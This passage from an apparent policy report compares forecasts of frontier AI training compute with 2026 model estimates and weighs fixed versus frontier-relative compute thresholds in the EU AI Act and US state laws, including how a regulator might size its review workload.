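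An older forecast also came close. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues wrote that with growth of 4× a year, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year and be over 1,000 times larger than models of 10^24 FLOP by 2026. Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, a few weeks late, and Astra is 940 times larger than a model of 10^24 FLOP. The frontier grew by only about 2.9× a year from Gemini Ultra to Astra, so both predictions would have missed by much more if they had depended on several more years of growth.

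OpenAI's models also show the delay. Transformer notes that each GPT generation had been roughly 100 times as large as the one before, which would have put GPT-5's pretraining at about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI reached nearly that total with GPT-6 Astra, one generation and 13 months after GPT-5.

### Informal estimates above 10^27 FLOP

No model has a listed estimate above 10^27 FLOP, but Astra's is only 6% below it. The likely error in that estimate is much larger than 6%, so Astra's actual training compute could be above 10^27 FLOP.

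Informal estimates from outside the companies put at least one other 2026 model above it, with about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These estimates are based on how large a model the latest server racks can run at a useful speed, and how much compute a developer could have spent on training one. With an assumed 1.3 trillion or so active parameters, the 6 × N × D rule implies about 170 trillion training tokens, eleven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

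Such a calculation is better evidence of what a company could have trained than of what it did train. McCandlish's remarks make the figure for Mythos 5 less likely, although they allow for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0, a model of the same generation, is also much lower. The informal figures shouldn't go into the firm or speculative counts, but they are a good reason to treat the highest count as unsettled.

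If both models did use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and Astra's figure is right, two models are above 10^27, which matches Kumar and Manning's median. If neither did, the count is zero, which is also inside their interval. Only six or more models would have proved the forecast wrong, so this is a weak test. Epoch AI expected the first models above 10^27 about a year after the first above 10^26, which would be in 2026. Whether that happened depends on the same undisclosed figures.

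The conclusion about the largest run doesn't depend on them, because even 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is only a quarter of what growth of 4.6× a year would have produced by September.

### Slower growth, fewer developers or secrecy

A low count of models above 10^26 FLOP could mean that the largest runs grew more slowly than expected, that fewer developers trained models near that size, or that developers did not disclose their models' compute. The count formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall each could explain.

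Kumar and Manning's forecast is 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, given a largest run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP and a largest model share of 0.158. Using Astra as the largest run lowers this only to 14, so slower growth in the largest run explains little of the gap between their forecast and the known count. It explains more of the gap for Epoch AI, which expected a much larger frontier run.

A drop in the number of developers would have a bigger effect. With Astra as the largest run and a share of 0.5, the formula gives only four or five new models. The mid-2025 list shows some signs of such a drop. Eleven developers released models in 2024 with estimates above 10^25 FLOP, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Aramco. In the first half of 2025, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Huawei released models on the list. Half a year is a short period, and some of the others may have been between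 releases. But a model of 10^26 FLOP costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25, so it would make sense if some had stopped trying to keep up.

Neither explanation lowers the forecast number to one, yet Astra is the only 2026 model for which this report has an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Some of the shortfall must therefore come from missing compute estimates, unless compute has become more concentrated than in any recent year.

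Companies have become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored major developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2025 index used some new questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the two averages aren't fully comparable, but a fall this large is consistent with the growing number of models without compute estimates.

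A model without a compute estimate wasn't necessarily trained with a lot of compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and Astra scored 169, but no Anthropic model is among the seven with the highest compute estimates. Fable 5.2 may have used more compute than any of those seven, or Anthropic may have reached a higher score with less. A forecaster who assumed that every model as capable as Astra used as much compute would probably overcount the models above a given compute level.

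Scoring these forecasts would require much less disclosure than the exact figures that Bachler and two coauthors want companies to publish. If each developer said which of its base models were above 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, anyone could count the models above each threshold, and no company would have to reveal exactly how much compute its largest run used.

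## Choosing a threshold: a fixed level or a distance from the largest run

The main compute thresholds in law are all fixed levels:

| Rule | Level (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
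| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |

The 10^26 level in Kumar and Manning's forecast comes from the Diffusion Framework, an export control rule from the last days of the Biden administration. The rule never took effect for most companies.

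California's SB 53 places some duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and heavier ones on developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's approach. In California, the compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

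### What the EU level does

The EU uses its lower level to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Its provider then has to test it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the level, or of learning that the model will reach it. When it does, it can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also apply the same requirements to a model below the level if it is capable enough.

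Kumar and Manning weren't sure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models, or whether the law would apply to models already on the market. The Commission says that the generators usually count and that the law does cover existing models, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Both answers bring more models into scope. But a forecast of all releases overstates the EU's workload, because it includes models available only in China, and some companies may keep a large model out of Europe to avoid the rules.

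A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $13 million to $27 million at the rental prices in the first section. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of the legal level, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expected few modifications to qualify. The rule should therefore add little to a count of base models for now, though heavier post-training could change that.

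### Pressure to change it

The Commission can change the 10^25 level through a delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher level to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to pass the level within months.

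The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems among the changes, but no change to the compute threshold, which appears to still be 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

A recital in the EU AI Act (an explanatory note at the front of the law) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to adjust the level. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. But more efficient hardware makes large runs affordable to more developers, which is a reason to raise the level if the aim is to cover only the leaders.

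The wording of the presumption is a reason to raise the threshold. The legal standard compares a model with "the most advanced models," which improve every year, but the compute threshold that stands in for this standard has stayed the same. In 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP used a fifth as much compute as the largest run. In 2026, such a model uses about a hundredth as much, so the presumption that it matches the best models is much harder to defend.

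### How a fixed level moves down the distribution

These figures show what has happened to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and what would happen to it if the largest run reached 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The 2023 count is from Kumar and Manning's data. The other counts come from the count formula, with an allocation gradient (k) of 1 and a largest model share (L) of 0.158, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range.

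| Largest run (FLOP) | 10^25 as a fraction of it | New models above 10^25 per year | Their share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 (Gemini Ultra, 2023) | 1/5 | 4 | 80% |
| 9.4 × 10^26 (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | 1/94 | 29 | 99% |
| 3 × 10^27 | 1/300 | 36 | 99.7% |

Most of the models that have passed the level since 2023 are small compared with the largest runs, and together they use little of the year's compute. Including them adds almost nothing for a regulator who wants to cover most of the compute, but a regulator worried about what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do may still want to include them all.

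The 10^25 FLOP level is also approaching the middle of the distribution. In 2023, the median notable base model with known compute was roughly 2.5 orders of magnitude below Gemini Ultra. If the distribution still has the same shape, 10^25 FLOP will be the median when the largest run reaches about 3 × 10^27. This would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028 if the largest run grows 2.5× to 3.5× a year, which chip supply could support. Including the many small models missing from the data on notable models would lower the median and delay the date.

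Passing the level is also getting cheaper. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million to $21 million at the same rental prices. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 1.49× a year, the cost will fall to between $1.4 million and $2.9 million in five years. Many universities and mid-sized companies could afford that, so a rule written for a few of the richest developers would then apply to organizations with no compliance department.

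### Measuring from the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold moves up with the largest run. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained in that period has to meet the requirements if it is at least a tenth as large.

Their forecast for such thresholds is nearly flat. The table gives the range of their yearly median forecasts, the lowest and highest limits of their 90% intervals, and the number of models in the data for past years.

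| Distance from the largest run to date | Median new models a year, 2025–2028 | 90% intervals | Count formula, L = 0.158 | Observed in 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 6–8 | 2–17 | 7 | 3, 4, 5, 5 |
| 1 order | 14–16 | 6–35 | 15 | 7, 19, 16, 11 |
| 1.5 orders | 20–24 | 11–55 | 22 | 11, 27, 22, 17 |

The flat medians follow from the assumptions. When k is 1, the number of models within d orders of magnitude of the year's largest run is 2.3 × d/L. The growth rate doesn't affect this number because growth raises the threshold and the models' training compute by the same factor. Kumar and Manning also draw L from the same distribution every year from 2025 to 2028, so the median stays nearly constant.

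The same formula explains the width of the intervals. The middle 90% of the sampled values of L range from about 0.07, which gives 34 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, to 0.37, which gives 6. The simulation's widest interval for a single year is similar, at 7 to 35.

Their 2024 result shows how L affects the count. They fixed that year's largest run at the size of GPT-4o, which makes L about 0.07 in their model, and got a median of 31 models within one order of magnitude of it. That is twice the forecast for any later year, even though the rule and the value of k are the same. Epoch AI's range of 3 to 56 near-frontier models for 2030 better shows how uncertain the number is.

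Past counts still partly support the claim that relative thresholds are steadier. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of new models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 7 a year to 25, while the number within one order of magnitude of the frontier fell from 19 to 11. A relative threshold removes the trend in a regulator's workload but not the yearly swings. With enough staff for 15 models a year, a regulator using the relative threshold would have had half as much work as planned in 2020 and a backlog in 2021.

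### Should older models stay in scope?

The usual objection to a relative threshold is that a model doesn't become safer when someone else trains a larger one. A relative threshold would have covered a new model the size of GPT-4o the day before xAI released Grok 3 but not the day after, even though the model's abilities would have been the same. If the danger is that a model can help someone attack a power grid, the size of the largest run is irrelevant. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice of threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

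One argument for setting the threshold relative to the largest run is that the largest models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has tested before. By the time smaller models catch up, testers know what to look for and potential victims have had time to prepare. This is a good reason to use a relative threshold when deciding which models deserve an expensive first examination. The argument is much weaker for duties such as preventing theft or reporting incidents, because a known danger can persist long after testers have described it.

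Classifying each model once, at release, solves part of the problem. A model within the boundary at release then remains subject to the rule after the frontier moves on. If 15 new models a year fall within the boundary, the total in scope reaches 60 after four years. This growth is linear, whereas Kumar and Manning's total above a fixed level grows with the square of time. Classification at release still leaves out new models that match an older frontier model but fall below the current boundary.

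Relative thresholds also depend on a figure that competitors keep secret. A developer knows whether its own run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but it can't tell whether that run is within a factor of ten of Astra unless OpenAI discloses Astra's compute. If the public estimate is wrong by up to a factor of three, the boundary could be from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At L = 0.158, a threefold error adds or removes about seven models, half the expected number.

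A regulator with access to the developers' figures could solve this by publishing a new level at regular intervals. Developers would have a fixed level for each period, and the level would still follow the frontier. Erben and colleagues propose something similar for the EU, with regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. A schedule would also avoid the uncertainty companies have faced since 2025 about when the EU level might change and by how much.

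### How well compute stands in for capability

Improvements in algorithms are a problem for any compute threshold. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halves every eight to nine months. Together with cheaper hardware, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability about a thousandfold in five years.

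Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right level at the end of 2023. At the CNAS rate, a developer could reach the same capability with 4 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. To keep covering that capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold while the largest runs grew. With Astra as the largest run and L = 0.158, the formula gives about 48 new models a year above 5 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 29 above 10^25. With k = 0.8, which fits the data on smaller models better, it gives about 90. The count therefore rises even faster if the regulator lowers the threshold in this way than if it stays fixed.

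Relative thresholds are less affected by this problem as long as better methods spread quickly, because the leaders benefit too. But relative thresholds fail in the same way when one developer is far more efficient than the others. If Anthropic's Sam McCandlish is right about the compute used for the company's 2026 models, most of them are outside California's definition of a frontier model and near or below the boundary set by Astra, although some of these advanced the state of the art.

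Distillation creates a larger gap, because a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and the small model gains abilities that took far more compute to produce. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so generating the tokens uses 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on them uses another 4.8 × 10^22. The total is about 2% of the compute that Meta used to train the large model.

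The EU's definition of training compute includes the generation of synthetic data, so it would count both steps, but together they would still total less than a tenth of 10^25 FLOP. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. This example would cost less than that.

A cumulative count of training compute includes heavier post-training, so a regulator only has to make sure developers report it. Compute used while answering users is harder to handle because it isn't part of training, and the same model can perform much better when it has longer to work on a problem.

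### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms and argue that a threshold doesn't need to measure danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, recommend using compute as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly describes compute as a trigger for reporting and evaluations.

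Compute thresholds can also be applied earlier than capability tests, which require a finished model. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers should notify a regulator when they commit resources to pretraining, which would give the regulator months to prepare. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, agrees in its otherwise critical primer *The Limits of Thresholds* that compute is easy to compare across systems and available early in development.

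It is less clear whether outsiders can check the figures. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to do this, including comparing a hardware-based estimate with one based on parameters, monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Comparing the two estimates would catch large discrepancies, but not a developer that reported every input falsely.

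The filter argument is convincing for models that a threshold includes by mistake. Their developers notify the regulator, which looks at the evidence, and the heavy duties never apply. A filter doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. The EU can designate smaller models to cover these cases, but the Commission first has to find them.

A regulator could instead test capability directly. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores on several benchmarks into one measure, weighted by a statistical method that finds what the scores have in common. The authority would choose a reference model, and any model that scored high enough relative to it would qualify. This would catch an efficient or distilled model that a compute threshold would miss. But the study's example benchmarks,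 such as GPQA and the programming test HumanEval, are now too easy to separate the leading models, so the tests would need frequent replacement. The authority would also still have to choose between an absolute threshold, which keeps the same reference model, and a relative one, which updates it.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Another proposal is to classify companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for rules that apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research and development.

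The compute data strengthen the case for a company-wide rule. Final training runs use a small part of a developer's research compute, so a threshold for released models doesn't cover most of what the company does, including any models it uses only internally. A company-wide rule would also cover Anthropic's models whether or not they passed 10^26 FLOP, and nobody would have to decide whether GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are one model or three.

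There are also far fewer developers than models. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, all 11 models from the first half of 2025 came from five developers. Companies that release several large models a year would add to the model count without giving a regulator more companies to know well.

A small new company could build a capable model while staying below any spending or revenue threshold, either by distilling a leading model or by finding a much cheaper way to train one. A revenue test can also miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. Testers can't use company-wide rules to decide which models to examine first. These rules suit duties that concern the whole organization, such as security and internal risk management, better than the testing of particular models. California's law combines compute and revenue thresholds, but its revenue test applies only to developers that have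 trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so it can't catch a company whose models are all smaller.

### A regulator that can review 20 models a year

Suppose a regulator has enough staff to review 20 new models in 2027 and expects the largest run that year to be 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times the size of Astra. With k = 1, the threshold that gives 20 models is

largest run × e^(−20 × L)

If L is 0.1, the threshold is 14% of the largest run, or 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If L is 0.3, it is 0.25% of the largest run, or 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 55, although the regulator's staff and the largest run are the same. The next table gives the number of new models above more familiar levels.

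| Threshold (FLOP) | New models if L = 0.1 | New models if L = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 57 | 19 |
| 10^26 | 34 | 11 |
| 3 × 10^26 (one tenth of the largest run) | 23 | 8 |

At L = 0.3, the EU's present level would suit this regulator almost perfectly. At L = 0.1, it would cover nearly three times as many models as the staff could review. The regulator can't assume last year's value will hold, because L fell from about 0.37 in 2023 to 0.10 in 2024.

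Lowering k to 0.8 barely changes the threshold for 20 models at L = 0.1, but raises it to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at L = 0.3, because there the threshold is far enough below the frontier for the additional small models to exceed it.

A compromise at L = 0.158 would put the threshold at 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would then get 32 models if L turned out to be 0.1 and 11 if it were 0.3. That is better than choosing the wrong extreme, but still risks a long backlog or leaving staff with half their time free.

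Separating notification from review works better. Developers would report every run above 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator would review the 20 largest. Even at L = 0.1, it would receive only about one notification a week. It could set a review level each quarter, aiming to review five models, and adjust it as notifications arrived, rather than wait until December to find out which models were the largest. It could also calculate L from the reported figures instead of guessing.

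The EU already has the notification half of this system, but it applies the full set of duties at the same 10^25 level. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a year, they could spend nearly two person-years on each of 20 models, or about seven and a half person-months on each of 57.

Reviewing only the 20 largest models leaves out some near the frontier when many developers use similar amounts of compute. At L = 0.1, those 20 would account for 86% of the year's training compute, and about three models within a factor of ten of the largest run would go unreviewed. At L = 0.3, the 20 largest would account for nearly all the compute, and the last few would be hundreds of times smaller than the frontier. The regulator could skip some of those and instead review models that scored unusually well for their compute.
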